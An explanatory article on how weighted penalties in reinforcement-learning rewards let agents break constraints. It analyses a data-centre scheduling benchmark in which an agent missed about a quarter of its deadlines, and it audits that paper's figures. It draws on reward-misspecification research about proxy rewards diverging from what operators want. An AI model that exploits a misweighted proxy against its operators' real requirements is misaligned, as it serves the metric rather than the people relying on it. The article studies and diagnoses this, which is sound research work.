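# When a reinforcement-learning penalty is too small: how agents learn to break a constraint

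## What does it mean for a penalty to be too small?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. After each decision it receives a number, called the reward, and it aims to find the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Engineers have applied it to robots, traffic, power systems and managing large computer clusters.

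Most such tasks involve several quantities. The operator of a computer cluster, for example, cares about the electricity bill and carbon emissions, and has also promised customers that their work will finish on time. The learning program takes only one number as its reward, so the designer usually multiplies each quantity by a weight, adds up the results, and subtracts a penalty for each broken promise. If breaking a promise saves enough electricity and carbon to raise the reward by more than the penalty lowers it, the behaviour with the highest reward breaks the promise, and a program that learns well will tend to find that behaviour.

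### A scheduler that can wait

*DCcluster-Opt* (Guillen-Perez, Naug and colleagues, 2025) simulates a scheduler, a single program that decides where and when AI jobs run across data centres on several continents. This program is the *agent*, and everything it acts on (the data centres, the jobs, the power grids) is the *environment*. The simulation advances in steps of 15 minutes.

At each step the agent receives a description of the situation, called the *state*. This scheduler's state contains 34 numbers for each waiting job. Four encode the time of day and year. Five describe the job: its origin, the processor cores and graphics chips it requires, its running time, and the minutes left before its deadline. The other 25 describe the five data centres, with five numbers for each: free cores, free graphics chips, free memory, the local electricity price and the carbon intensity of the local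 grid. The agent then picks an *action* for each job, either deferring it to the next step or sending it to one of the data centres. The simulator advances a quarter of an hour and returns the reward.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, defines it as a mapping from states to the probabilities of selecting each possible action. Learning changes the policy, and the aim is the largest expected *return*, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come:

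G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Guillen-Perez and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward four hours away counts for about 85% of an immediate one, and a reward a day away for about 38%. When a scheduler's rewards are all costs, delaying a cost makes it count for less, so the agent has a slight incentive to wait even when waiting saves no money.

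Electricity prices usually rise and fall over the day, and so does carbon intensity, the amount of carbon dioxide a grid emits per kilowatt-hour. In California, solar power gives both a marked daily pattern. They also differ between places. In one decision that Guillen-Perez and colleagues reproduce, the carbon intensities at three data centres were 194, 120 and 112 grams per kilowatt-hour, so a job that uses 500 kilowatt-hours would cause 97 kilograms of emissions at the first and 56 at the third. Moving the job to the third data centre incurs a fee per gigabyte, uses some energy and takes some time, whereas waiting for a grid to get cleaner only takes time.

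But the job has a deadline. It runs under a *service-level agreement* (SLA), a promise about service quality, and each postponement leaves less time to finish it. The two savings can also conflict, since the cheapest electricity at a given moment may not be the cleanest.

### One number out of three quantities

A reward for this scheduler could look as follows:

r = −(w_cost × cost / n_cost + w_carbon × carbon / n_carbon + w_SLA × violations)

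Cost is the dollars spent on electricity during the step. Carbon is the kilograms of carbon dioxide emitted. Violations are jobs that finished after their deadline. Each w is a *weight*, and each n is a *normalisation factor*, a divisor that scales a raw quantity down to a convenient size. The minus sign makes these quantities reduce the reward, so the best possible value is zero. The penalty is w_SLA, the reward lost for each late job.

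*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) uses the term scalarisation function for any function that projects several values onto one, and a reward built this way is a *scalarised reward*. One reason for the practice is what Sutton called the reward hypothesis, the idea that maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. Another is convenience, since standard learning algorithms take a single number as the reward. According to *A Multi-Agent system for Multi-Objective constrained optimization* (Filippini, 2026), designers in computing and networking commonly combine the cost and the violations in one weighted sum and choose the weights by hand.

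Adding several quantities into one sum sets an *exchange rate* between them. Decision analysts call this a value trade-off, which *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines as how much one must gain on one objective to make up for doing worse on another. In a simple example from Sutton and Barto's chapter, a robot that collects empty cans receives +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. One rescue cancels the reward from three cans, but nothing in the reward forbids the robot from letting its battery run flat.

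For the scheduler, a late job costs w_SLA and a kilogram of carbon dioxide costs w_carbon / n_carbon. Dividing one by the other, and doing the same for dollars, gives

- kilograms of carbon dioxide per late job = w_SLA × n_carbon / w_carbon
- dollars of electricity per late job = w_SLA × n_cost / w_cost

Guillen-Perez and colleagues give an example configuration with weights of 0.4 for electricity cost, 0.3 for carbon and 0.2 for deadlines. It divides the cost in dollars by 10,000 and the carbon dioxide in kilograms by 100, but multiplies each deadline violation by 5, so the penalty in the formula above is 0.2 × 5 = 1. Although deadlines have the smallest weight, one late job therefore counts as much as about 333 kilograms of carbon dioxide or $25,000 of electricity.

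The same arithmetic makes one kilogram of carbon dioxide worth $75, or $75,000 a tonne, far above any price a carbon market has reached. The configuration also has a fourth term, for data-transfer fees, with a weight of 0.1 and a divisor of 50. A dollar spent on data transfer therefore counts fifty times as much as a dollar spent on electricity, which probably nobody intended. The file is only illustrative, but such rates are hard to notice until someone does the division.

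### Why a weight means nothing by itself

Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *Reward Functions*, the online documentation of the same scheduler, lists default scale settings that differ from the defaults in the paper. Keeping the three weights at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 and swapping only the scale settings gives these exchange rates:

| Scale settings | Divisor for dollars | Divisor for kilograms | Multiplier per violation | One late job in electricity | One late job in carbon dioxide |
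|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, listed defaults | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | $500 | 67 kg |
| Paper, example configuration | 10,000 | 100 | 5 | $25,000 | 333 kg |
| Online documentation, defaults | 100,000 | 100 | 10 | $500,000 | 667 kg |

The dollar price of a late job varies a thousandfold while the weights stay the same. In *Position*, a paper that argues against fixed penalties in deep learning, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make the general point that a coefficient "has no meaning on its own", because it only weighs one quantity against others that may be in different units.

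The documentation calculates a job's energy by multiplying its number of cores by its hours, and labels the result kilowatt-hours. That is correct only if each core draws a kilowatt, but Guillen-Perez and colleagues budget about 20 watts per core. The "dollars" in the table's last row are therefore not true dollar amounts.

Another option, on by default according to the documentation, rescales every term during training by subtracting its running average and dividing by its running standard deviation. If the designer multiplies the penalty per violation by ten, that term's standard deviation also grows tenfold, so the two changes cancel and the agent receives the same reward as before. Only the weight that multiplies the rescaled term still has an effect. The effective penalty for a late job becomes that weight divided by the running standard deviation of the violation count, which drifts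 as the agent's behaviour changes.

Guillen-Perez and colleagues advise tuning the normalisation factors to the expected size of each quantity so that no term dominates. This does not set the right trade-off between carbon emissions and missed deadlines, though, because the usual level of emissions has no bearing on how many kilograms of carbon a missed deadline is worth.

People are known to be bad at making this correction in their heads. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) tested it in two experiments. When an analyst rescales each attribute by the gap between its best and worst outcomes, a wider gap calls for a larger weight. When people were asked directly how important each attribute was, the resulting weights did not change with the gap at all. Weights from questions about concrete trade-offs, or about the swing from worst outcome to best,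 did change, but less than the theory requires. A designer who chooses weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 because cost matters most and deadlines least is rating importance directly, the method that did worst. British government guidance on comparing policy options, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, recommends "swing weighting", which accounts for both the importance of a criterion and the distance between the best and worst options on it.

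### Objectives and constraints

Electricity cost is an *objective*, because lower is always better but the operator will accept a slightly higher cost in return for enough of something else. A *constraint* is a requirement the designer wants met regardless of what could be gained by breaking it, or a limit on how often such a requirement may be broken. Ramirez and colleagues treat a solution that violates a requirement as inadmissible, however well it performs otherwise.

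A weighted sum treats the constraint as another objective. In Filippini's example, a small computing node near its users has to decide how many copies of a program to keep ready for incoming requests. As a constrained problem, the task is to minimise the cost of the copies while keeping the probability of rejecting a request within a tolerance, which Filippini sets at 5%. As a reward, it becomes 1 minus a weighted sum of the cost and the rejection probability. This reward doesn't include the 5% tolerance, so going from 4% to 6% lowers it exactly as much as going from 1% to 3%, and a large enough saving on copies offsets either increase.

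The scheduler's formula has the same property. Each late job lowers the reward by w_SLA, whether it is the first of the month or the thousandth, and no number of late jobs turns the deduction into a prohibition. Ramirez and colleagues also see a loss of accountability, because raising a permitted rate of late jobs from 1% to 3% is a visible change to a specification, while halving a weight has much the same effect but looks like routine tuning.

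They consider a penalty more natural than a constraint for a soft preference, or for a quantity with no clear threshold between acceptable and unacceptable. Many deadlines are like that. If a nightly batch job finishes at seven instead of six, it may bother no one, and an operator who treated its deadline as inviolable would spend more on electricity and cause more emissions for no benefit.

In practice, designers often choose their weights by trial and error. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, illustrate the usual routine with a water reservoir. The designer sets a large penalty for floods, a reward for power output and a deduction for every step without enough irrigation water, then trains the agent, watches what it does, and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour looks acceptable. They call this process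 "semi-blind". Doubling the reward for power need not double the power, because the relation between weights and outcomes may well be non-linear. The engineer who picks the numbers is also guessing at someone else's preferences, perhaps a government's in the case of the reservoir.

### Too small compared with what?

The reward in the software thus differs from the preferences of the people it serves. The *proxy reward* is the one the agent trains on, and the *true reward* expresses what the designer wants. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses the term *misweighting* for cases where the two rewards capture the same considerations but differ on their relative importance. In the paper's example, a traffic controller's true reward combines commute time with acceleration, which is included because hard acceleration raises carbon emissions. A proxy that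 gives acceleration too little weight penalizes emissions too little.

Other faults in the reward can produce similar behaviour. Pan and colleagues distinguish misweighting from proxies that measure a different thing, such as average speed instead of commute time, and proxies that cover too small an area, such as highways without the local streets. If the scheduler's reward counted late jobs in only one of five data centres, a larger penalty would not protect deadlines in the other four.

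With misweighting, a penalty is too small only relative to what someone wants. Suppose the reward sets one late job equal to 333 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and the agent lets a job run late to save 500 kilograms. This is an error for an operator who would accept a late job only to save at least 1,000 kilograms, and the penalty should have been about three times as large. Another operator, whose work nobody is waiting for, might accept a late job to save 200 kilograms. For that operator, the agent made a good choice and the penalty is, if anything, too large.

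A real constraint sets a limit, such as one late job in a hundred, and gives no acceptable trade-off to compare the penalty against. The penalty is then too small if the policy that earns the most reward exceeds the limit. Whether it does depends on the reward weights, how much waiting saves on the actual grids, and how tight the deadlines are. The break-even penalty, at which missing a deadline and meeting it give the same total reward, can therefore differ from one job to the next. A high count of late jobs doesn't prove that the penalty is too small, since a badly trained agent may miss deadlines even when meeting them would have earned it more reward.

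## How did scheduling agents in a data-centre benchmark come to miss a quarter of their deadlines?

In the main experiment of Guillen-Perez and colleagues, the scheduling agent finished 25.47% of its jobs late. A simple rule that ran every job at the site where it originated finished 0.02% late. The paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, attributes the agent's delays to its reward, which penalised late jobs so little that the agent postponed work to save money and carbon.

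The published numbers don't fit well with the explanation that the penalty was too small. An agent that gives up deadlines in exchange for reward should earn more reward than a scheduling rule that meets them, but by the paper's figures, this agent seems to have earned less.

### Five sites and thirty days

The simulated cluster had data centres in California, Germany, Chile, Singapore and New South Wales, which differed in climate, electricity prices and hardware. California had 1,000 graphics chips and 50,000 processor cores, while Chile had 300 chips and 110,000 cores. Each run covered 30 days from the start of July 2023, in 2,880 steps of 15 minutes. The researchers averaged the results over ten random seeds.

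The jobs came from records that the Chinese company Alibaba published in 2020 from a real cluster. According to Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *External Input Data*, the developers dropped every job shorter than 15 minutes, stretched two months of records to a year by repeating the daily and weekly patterns, and randomly assigned each job a site of origin, favouring populous regions and places where it was daytime.

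The agent learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains one neural network to choose actions and others to estimate how much reward will follow. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *Overview* explains that a deferred job waits in a central queue until the agent sends it somewhere. The agent can't escape a penalty by deferring a job for ever, because once the deadline has passed, the simulator overrides the agent and sends the job to its site of origin.

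Guillen-Perez and colleagues compared the agent with five fixed rules. One kept jobs local. The others sent each job to the site with the cleanest electricity, the cheapest electricity or the most free processor capacity, or to each site in turn. They also tested the agent once without the option to defer jobs and once without the option to move them between sites.

| Scheduler | Total cost | CO2 (tonnes) | Late jobs | Transfer fees | Average core use | Average graphics-chip use | Deferrals |
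|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep local | $101,349 | 328 | 0.02% | $0 | 3.4% | 11.4% | 0 |
| Each site in turn | $100,896 | 329 | 0.00% | $3,580 | 3.5% | 11.9% | 0 |
| Lowest carbon | $99,845 | 311 | 1.32% | $3,273 | 3.2% | 12.6% | 0 |
| Lowest price | $94,119 | 325 | 1.15% | $3,572 | 3.8% | 11.9% | 0 |
| Most available | $107,067 | 325 | 1.70% | $2,927 | 2.4% | 15.6% | 0 |
| Agent | $92,401 | 308.7 | 25.47% | $4,203 | 5.0% | 6.5% | 474 |
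| Agent, no deferral | $92,618 | 308 | 25.42% | $4,131 | 4.7% | 6.6% | 0 |
| Agent, no moving | $101,346 | 327 | 23.12% | $0 | 3.4% | 11.4% | 432 |

The agent cut the total cost by 9% and emissions by 6% compared with keeping jobs local. The lowest-carbon rule's emissions were within about two tonnes of the agent's, and it finished 1.32% of jobs late.

In a conference talk on 4 December 2025, Guillen-Perez and colleagues called the agent's policy "balanced" and criticised rule-based methods for their high rate of violations, although no rule in the table exceeds 1.70%. Their main result was a saving of 19.82% in cost and 16.78% in carbon against a baseline that matches the keep-local rule, and the accompanying table left out the share of late jobs. That result combined the same scheduling policy with a second agent that controlled the cooling. Slightly more than half of the money saved came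 from the cooling. Changing the cooling is unlikely to make late jobs finish on time, so the saving presumably came with about a quarter of the deadlines missed.

### What one late job cost the agent

An appendix to the paper lists the reward used in training. It has five terms:

- electricity cost, with a weight of 0.5 and a divisor of 100,000
- carbon emissions, with a weight of 0.3 and a divisor of 10
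- data-transfer fees, with a weight of 0.2 and a divisor of 1
- late jobs, with a weight of 0.1 and a multiplier of 5
- carbon emissions from data transfer, with a weight of 0.1 and a divisor of 1

A late job therefore lowers the reward by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points. A kilogram of carbon dioxide lowers it by 0.3 / 10 = 0.03, a dollar of transfer fees by 0.2, and a dollar of electricity by 0.5 / 100,000 = 0.000005. Dividing 0.5 by each of these gives the exchange rates. One late job counts as much as

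- 16.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide
- $2.50 of data transfer
- $100,000 of electricity

The electricity rate gave the agent almost no reason to spend less on electricity. Under the keep-local rule, the whole cluster's electricity bill for the month came to $101,349, worth 0.51 points, or about as much as one late job. The agent spent about $13,000 less and earned 0.07 points for it, the same as for emitting 2.2 kilograms less carbon dioxide. A dollar of transfer fees counted 40,000 times as much as a dollar of electricity.

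Hewlett Packard Enterprise's online documentation gives a different formula for electricity, which treats every core as drawing a kilowatt and ignores graphics chips and cooling. With about 13,000 cores busy on average, the month's electricity penalty would still be only four or five points. Under either formula, the agent's lower electricity bill was a by-product of something else it was doing.

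Carbon had a much larger effect. At 0.03 points per kilogram, the penalty for the cluster's emissions that month was almost 10,000 points. If the agent missed deadlines for the sake of anything else, it was to cut carbon, and the penalty for a late job does look low, as it equalled the penalty for emitting 16.7 kilograms. The example configuration elsewhere in the same paper sets it at the equivalent of 333 kilograms, twenty times as much.

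Missing a deadline is worthwhile only if it saves more than 16.7 kilograms of carbon. The paper doesn't give the number of jobs in a run, but the original two months of records held millions of jobs, and the prepared year has a "comparable order of magnitude". Even one million jobs a year would mean about 80,000 in 30 days. The keep-local rule's 328 tonnes would then come to about 4 kilograms per job, including the consumption of idle machines and cooling. Even cutting an average job's emissions to zero would save too little carbon to offset the penalty for one missed deadline, so only an unusually large job would be worth finishing late.

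### The agent's score on its own reward

Applying the same weights to the published results gives an estimate of each scheduler's reward over the month. Keeping jobs local lost 328,000 × 0.03 = 9,840 points on carbon and nothing on transfers. The agent lost 9,261 points on carbon, 579 fewer, but it also lost 841 points on transfer fees. This put it about 260 points behind the keep-local rule before counting late jobs. It needed to save 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide to make up for its transfer fees, but it saved about 19.

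The late jobs widen the gap. The last column of the next table assumes 80,000 jobs in the month. It leaves out electricity because that comes to only about half a point on the metered bill, or four or five points under the documented formula.

| Scheduler | Lost on carbon | Lost on transfer fees | Total before deadlines | Total with 80,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep local | 9,840 | 0 | 9,840 | 9,848 |
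| Lowest carbon | 9,330 | 655 | 9,985 | 10,513 |
| Each site in turn | 9,870 | 716 | 10,586 | 10,586 |
| Agent, no moving | 9,810 | 0 | 9,810 | 19,058 |
| Agent, no deferral | 9,240 | 826 | 10,066 | 20,234 |
| Agent | 9,261 | 841 | 10,102 | 20,290 |

With 80,000 jobs, the agent would have finished about 20,000 late. Its carbon saving works out at roughly 1 kilogram per late job, although the reward penalised each late job as much as 16.7 kilograms of carbon.

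These calculations use published averages and could be off for several reasons. Emissions varied by about 7 tonnes between seeds. If the runs were independent, the 260-point gap before counting deadlines has a standard error of about 100 points, so the gap alone isn't overwhelming evidence. The talk gives the baseline's emissions as 328.7 tonnes, which would narrow the gap to about 240. In the other direction, the calculation omits the term for carbon from data transfer, because the paper doesn't report those emissions separately. Including it would lower the score of every scheduler that moves jobs.

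The number of jobs is the largest unknown, but it would have to be very small to reverse the result. Even if data transfer had been free, the agent's 579-point carbon saving would outweigh its late jobs only if the month contained fewer than about 4,550 jobs, or fewer than two per step for the entire cluster.

It is also not completely certain which reward the agents trained on. One passage of the paper refers readers to the example configuration section for details of the default reward. Under those weights, transfers carry only a small penalty, and the agent would lead the keep-local rule by about 50 points before counting missed deadlines. But each late job loses a full point, so the lead would disappear in any month with more than about 200 jobs.

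Discounting also complicates the comparison. It shrinks the lateness penalty, which arrives only when a job finishes late. But it also makes moving a job look worse, because transfer fees are charged when the job moves, while the carbon savings build up as it runs.

An operator might well want a penalty many times higher than 16.7 kilograms per missed deadline. Yet if the listed reward is the one the agent trained on, the low penalty can't fully explain its behaviour, because a policy with almost no late jobs would have earned more reward. Comparing policies on the training reward is a general way to distinguish badly chosen reward weights from poor training.

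### Deferral explains little of the lateness

The paper describes the cause as "excessive deferral". Its main text attributes the 25.47% to the agent's deferrals and reports 474 deferred tasks.

Comparing the full agent with a version that could not defer jobs should show whether deferral caused the missed deadlines. According to the results table, the version without deferral finished 25.42% of its jobs late, almost exactly the same share as the full agent. According to the discussion of the same table, it had no violations. These can't both be right. If the table is correct, deferral was not the cause, because the agent missed just as many deadlines without it.

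If the text is correct, 474 deferrals caused a quarter of all jobs to be late. Deferring one job makes at most one job late, unless it also holds up others, so the whole month would have contained fewer than about 1,900 jobs. That is less than one per step across five data centres, and far below the tens of thousands that the workload description implies. As a count of individual deferrals, 474 is too small, but it may measure something else.

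The comparison is also limited because Guillen-Perez and colleagues trained one agent and restricted its actions during testing, rather than training each of the three versions separately. In the version without deferral, the software discarded any choice to wait and drew another. In the version that couldn't move jobs, the software sent the job to its home site whenever the agent chose a distant one. These tests show what happens when a finished policy loses an option, but not what an agent would have learned if deferral had never been available. Training such an agent would best isolate the effect of deferral.

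### Was the work finished at all?

Average use of the graphics chips fell from 11.4% under the keep-local rule to 6.5% under the agent. One worrying explanation is that many jobs were stuck in queues or never ran, in which case some of the energy and carbon savings would come simply from doing less work.

The reported utilisation makes this unlikely. If the averages weight the five sites equally and jobs originate roughly in proportion to the population weights in the configuration, the keep-local figures correspond to about 12,500 busy cores and 275 busy graphics chips. Spreading that load evenly over the sites should produce averages of 3.5% for cores and 11.8% for chips. The rule that used each site in turn recorded 3.5% and 11.9%, so the assumptions seem sound.

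The agent's average use was 5.0% for cores and 6.5% for graphics chips, compared with 5.0% and 5.5% if all the work had gone to California. California has the fewest cores of the five sites, so a given amount of work raises average core use most when it runs there. If a quarter of the work had never run, average core use could not have exceeded about 3.7%. The agent apparently completed nearly all of the work and did most of it in California, where graphics chips are plentiful and the same load occupies a smaller share of them. This doesn't quite fit the paper's description of an agent that shifts jobs between sites, for instance to Chile when electricity there is clean and cheap.

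Queues at peak hours or a shortage of memory in California may have delayed some of the agent's jobs, but it is hard to see how they could have delayed a quarter of them. California's cores and chips would have been only a little over a quarter busy on average, even with so many jobs sent there. The most-available rule finished only 1.70% of jobs late, even though its utilisation is consistent with sending nearly everything to Chile, where the 300 graphics chips would have been about 78% busy.

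The time needed to move data does not explain the missed deadlines either. The rule that uses each site in turn moved about four in five jobs away from their origin and missed no deadlines.

The strangest case is the version of the agent that couldn't move jobs, which ran everything at the site of origin, as the keep-local rule did. The two had the same average use of cores and chips, and their costs differed by three dollars. They differed by only 432 deferrals, yet the agent finished 23.12% of jobs late and the rule 0.02%. As with the full agent, deferral could produce that difference only if the month had fewer than about 1,900 jobs.

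The late share is 23% when the agent can only wait, and 25% when it can only move jobs or can do both. If waiting and moving each caused delays of that size, doing both should have been noticeably worse. The similar figures suggest that something affected all three agent runs but not the rules. It could be a difference in how the software handles or counts late jobs, since the rules run inside the simulator while the agent controls it through a separate interface. The documentation is also inconsistent about what counts as a violation. The penalty applies to jobs that finish after their deadline, but Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *Evaluation* describes violations as failures to meet "latency or resource requirements". Settling this conjecture would require the logs of individual jobs.

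### What the agent could not see

Even if part of the late share is an artefact of counting, the transfer fees still need explaining. The agent lost 841 points to these fees and gained only 579 from the carbon it saved by moving jobs. It could have avoided the fees by leaving every job at its home data centre.

The agent had little chance of learning this job by job. Its observations include a job's origin, size, running time and deadline, but not how much data the job would have to send, what the transfer would cost, or how many jobs are already waiting at each site. The default agent therefore paid $2.50 in transfer fees for every half point of reward without being able to tell an expensive transfer from a cheap one. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *Sustain-Cluster Environment* says users can add queue lengths, and the paper suggests adding the transfer cost and delay for each destination.

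The listed simulation settings shuffle the order of the data centres at the start of each episode. The state includes an identification number for the job's origin, but the five numbers describing each data centre don't include that site's identification number. If training used this setting, the agent couldn't reliably identify which action would keep a job at its origin. The keep-local rule would then have been available in principle but nearly impossible to learn.

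A third difficulty is that the agent receives a single reward for all the decisions it makes in a step, with dozens of jobs waiting. The penalty for a late job may also arrive many steps after the choice that caused it. The agent therefore needs a great deal of experience to work out which decision was at fault.

SAC's bonus for randomness may also have mattered. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *Benchmarking Algorithms* shows that SAC maximises the reward plus a measure of how unpredictable its actions are. With the published setting and six available actions, this bonus can reach about 0.018 points per decision. That is much less than the 0.5-point penalty for a late job, but more than the average transfer fee, which was about five cents per job, or 0.01 points, if the month had 80,000 jobs. For many jobs, the agent could therefore have gained more from acting unpredictably than from avoiding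 the fee.

The paper shows the agent's reward rising steadily over a million training steps in five separate runs. The agent was therefore learning something, but a rising reward can level off below the score of a simple rule. The paper also says that good performance on the benchmark requires careful tuning of both the algorithm's settings and the reward.

### Do other results point the same way?

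An appendix compares SAC with three other learning algorithms, PPO, APPO and IMPALA, whose shares of late jobs were 25.50%, 26.74% and 29.29%. The APPO and IMPALA rows can't count as independent evidence because they contain no information beyond the SAC row. APPO's averages for cost, carbon, energy, water, late jobs and transfer fees all equal SAC's multiplied by 1.05, to the last printed digit, and IMPALA's equal SAC's multiplied by 1.15. The cost, for example, is $92,401 for SAC, $97,021 for APPO and $106,261 for IMPALA.

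PPO doesn't follow the pattern, but the paper's figures for it conflict. The appendix reports 470 deferrals and results close to SAC's, while the main text reports a late share of 29.6% and more than 3,500 deferrals.

Raising the penalty and retraining the agents would test this diagnosis directly, by showing whether they then miss a smaller share of their deadlines. Guillen-Perez and colleagues do not report such a test.

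The paper also reports a smaller experiment with three data centres, with very different results. The SAC agent finished 1.56% of jobs late, against 1.33% for the lowest-carbon rule, while emitting 7% less carbon dioxide and costing 11% less. The average delay was 1,095 minutes, or about 18 hours, compared with 112 minutes for the rule. This is much closer to the behaviour the paper describes in the five-site case, where the agent holds work back until conditions improve. Yet the agent missed very few deadlines, so the deadlines must have left plenty of room for waiting.

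According to the paper, all its SAC agents trained on the same reward. If so, the reward penalized one late job as much as 16.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide in both experiments, and the penalty alone can't explain why 1.56% of jobs were late in one and 25.47% in the other. The comparison is loose, because the paper gives few details of the three-site setup and doesn't report the spread across seeds.

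The researchers also trained a language model to imitate the three-site agent, using a text record of its decisions. The model beat the agent on every measure they report. It emitted slightly less carbon, cost slightly less, finished 1.15% of jobs late and cut the average delay to 355 minutes. This suggests that the agent had not found the best policy for its reward, although the paper doesn't list the transfer fees separately. When the researchers moved the language model to a cluster of five sites, it finished 1.08% of jobs late and emitted 5% less carbon dioxide than the lowest-carbon rule. In the main experiment, the agent that finished 25.47% of jobs late had beaten that rule on carbon by less than 1%.

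## At what penalty does breaking the constraint become the best policy?

For a scheduler that can save money and carbon by letting a job run late, subtracting the reward for finishing on time from the reward for finishing late gives

gain from being late = w_cost × dollars saved + w_carbon × kilograms saved − penalty

where the weights already include the normalisation factors. The gain is positive whenever the penalty is smaller than the weighted savings, so the break-even penalty equals the weighted savings.

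Suppose finishing a job late saves $6 and 60 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and the reward gives 0.1 points per dollar saved and 0.02 points per kilogram saved. The savings are worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.02 × 60 = 1.8 points. With a penalty of 1.5, finishing the job late raises the reward by 0.3 points, and with a penalty of 2 it lowers the reward by 0.2.

Often the agent knows only the probability that an action will break the constraint. If waiting always saves 1.8 points but makes the job late one time in ten, the agent should wait unless the penalty exceeds 18, because waiting ten times saves 18 points and produces one late job on average.

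The break-even penalty describes only the agent's incentive. The right penalty depends on the operator's preferences. An operator who would pay up to $50 to avoid a late job should set the penalty at 5 points, regardless of how much this job could save.

Designers rarely publish a break-even penalty, but Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) give one for the survival game Craftax in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*. Harmless animals are an easy source of food in the game, and the researchers wanted agents that leave them alone. They estimated that one more killing was worth about 2.5 points of game reward. They set the penalty at 10 points per killing for agents that should not kill at all. For agents allowed a small number of killings, they set it at only 1 point per killing within the allowance, deliberately below 2.5 so that the agents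 would use the allowance.

### Three kinds of jobs

In a real workload, finishing late saves more on some jobs than on others. Suppose there are three equally common types of job, for which finishing late saves 0.4, 1.8 and 5.0 points, and that finishing one job late doesn't affect the others. The best policy finishes a job late exactly when the saving exceeds the penalty.

| Penalty | Types that run late | Share of jobs late | Average saving per job |
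|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | All three | 100% | 2.40 |
| Between 0.4 and 1.8 | 1.8 and 5.0 | 67% | 2.27 |
| Between 1.8 and 5.0 | 5.0 only | 33% | 1.67 |
| Above 5.0 | None | 0% | 0 |

Raising the penalty from 2 to 4.9 changes nothing, but raising it from 1.79 to 1.81 halves the number of late jobs. Changing another weight can cause a similar jump. With the penalty at 1.82, a third of jobs run late. If the designer then raises the carbon weight by 5%, from 0.02 to 0.021 per kilogram, the saving on the middle type rises from 1.8 to 1.86 points, above the penalty, and two-thirds of jobs run late. The designer may not realize that changing the carbon weight affects deadlines.

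A small change in the environment can also cause a jump in the best policy. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) describes an agent that must outrun a treadmill to reach a room with a reward. Speeding the treadmill up slightly doesn't change the best policy if the agent is much faster than the treadmill, but it makes the room unreachable if the agent is only barely faster. For a scheduler, a slightly windier month could push a whole class of jobs across the break-even point.

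Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, analyses such jumps mathematically, mainly for language models. The value of each action changes continuously with the reward, by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest change in the reward, which is 100 times when the discount factor γ is 0.99. But the best action can switch abruptly where two actions are nearly tied. At a penalty of 1.8, the policy with two-thirds of jobs late earns 2.27 − 0.67 × 1.8 = 1.07 points per job, and the policy with one-third late also earns 1.67 − 0.33 × 1.8 = 1.07, so someone who monitors only the total reward would not notice that the number of late jobs had doubled.

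A bonus for randomness like the one in SAC, known as entropy regularisation, softens the steps. Xu proves that this makes the policy change continuously with the reward, at some cost in performance. For a single choice between late and on time, the best policy with such a bonus runs the job late with probability

1 / (1 + exp((penalty − saving) / α))

where α is the size of the bonus. The scheduling agent in the data-centre benchmark apparently trained with α at about 0.01. At that setting, the probability falls from 90% to 10% while the penalty rises by only 0.044 points, so the step is still almost vertical. A larger α would smooth it out, but the agent would then make some jobs late at random.

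*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports an abrupt response to the penalty in an experiment where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava. The researchers tried nine penalty weights from 0 to 1. When they added the penalty directly to the reward, the smallest non-zero weight, 0.01, was enough to bring contact with lava close to its minimum. If a safe route earned nearly as much reward as the dangerous one, the break-even penalty would have been close to zero. The algorithm may also have contributed, because it scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same task, so a tiny penalty can decide the ranking when the attempts are otherwise equal.

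With thousands of different jobs, the steps become small. The share of late jobs is the share whose saving exceeds the penalty, so it falls more or less smoothly as the penalty rises. Large steps remain where many jobs have nearly the same saving, for example when a customer submits the same program every night.

### Why the best policy jumps

The three-job example has eight policies that treat all jobs of a type alike, since each type can be late or on time. Each policy is a point on a graph with the share of late jobs on the horizontal axis and the average saving on the vertical axis. Six of the points are the corners of a hexagon, and the other two lie inside it. Policies that choose at random, such as running half the jobs of one type late, fill in the rest of the hexagon.

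Only the upper edge matters, because every point below it has a lower saving for the same share of late jobs. The edge starts at no saving with no late jobs, then rises to a saving of 1.67 points with 33% of jobs late, 2.27 points with 67% late, and 2.40 points with 100% late. The slopes of its three segments, 5.0, 1.8 and 0.4, are the three break-even penalties.

A fixed penalty determines which point on this edge is best. Points that earn the same total reward lie on a straight line whose slope is the penalty, and the best policy is where the highest such line touches the hexagon, normally at a corner. As the penalty rises, the line gets steeper. The same corner stays best over a range of penalties, until the line lies along the segment between that corner and the next. At that penalty, every policy on the segment is equally good, and above it the next corner is best.

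*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves that this is a general property of tasks with finitely many states and actions, where the aim is the best long-run average. The achievable combinations of outcomes form a convex polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. Each corner can be achieved by a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. Deterministic policies at neighbouring corners of the underlying set of behaviours differ in exactly one state, and mixing them requires random choices only in that state. For any fixed set of weights, at least one best policy is at a corner. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) obtains a similar polytope for discounted rewards.

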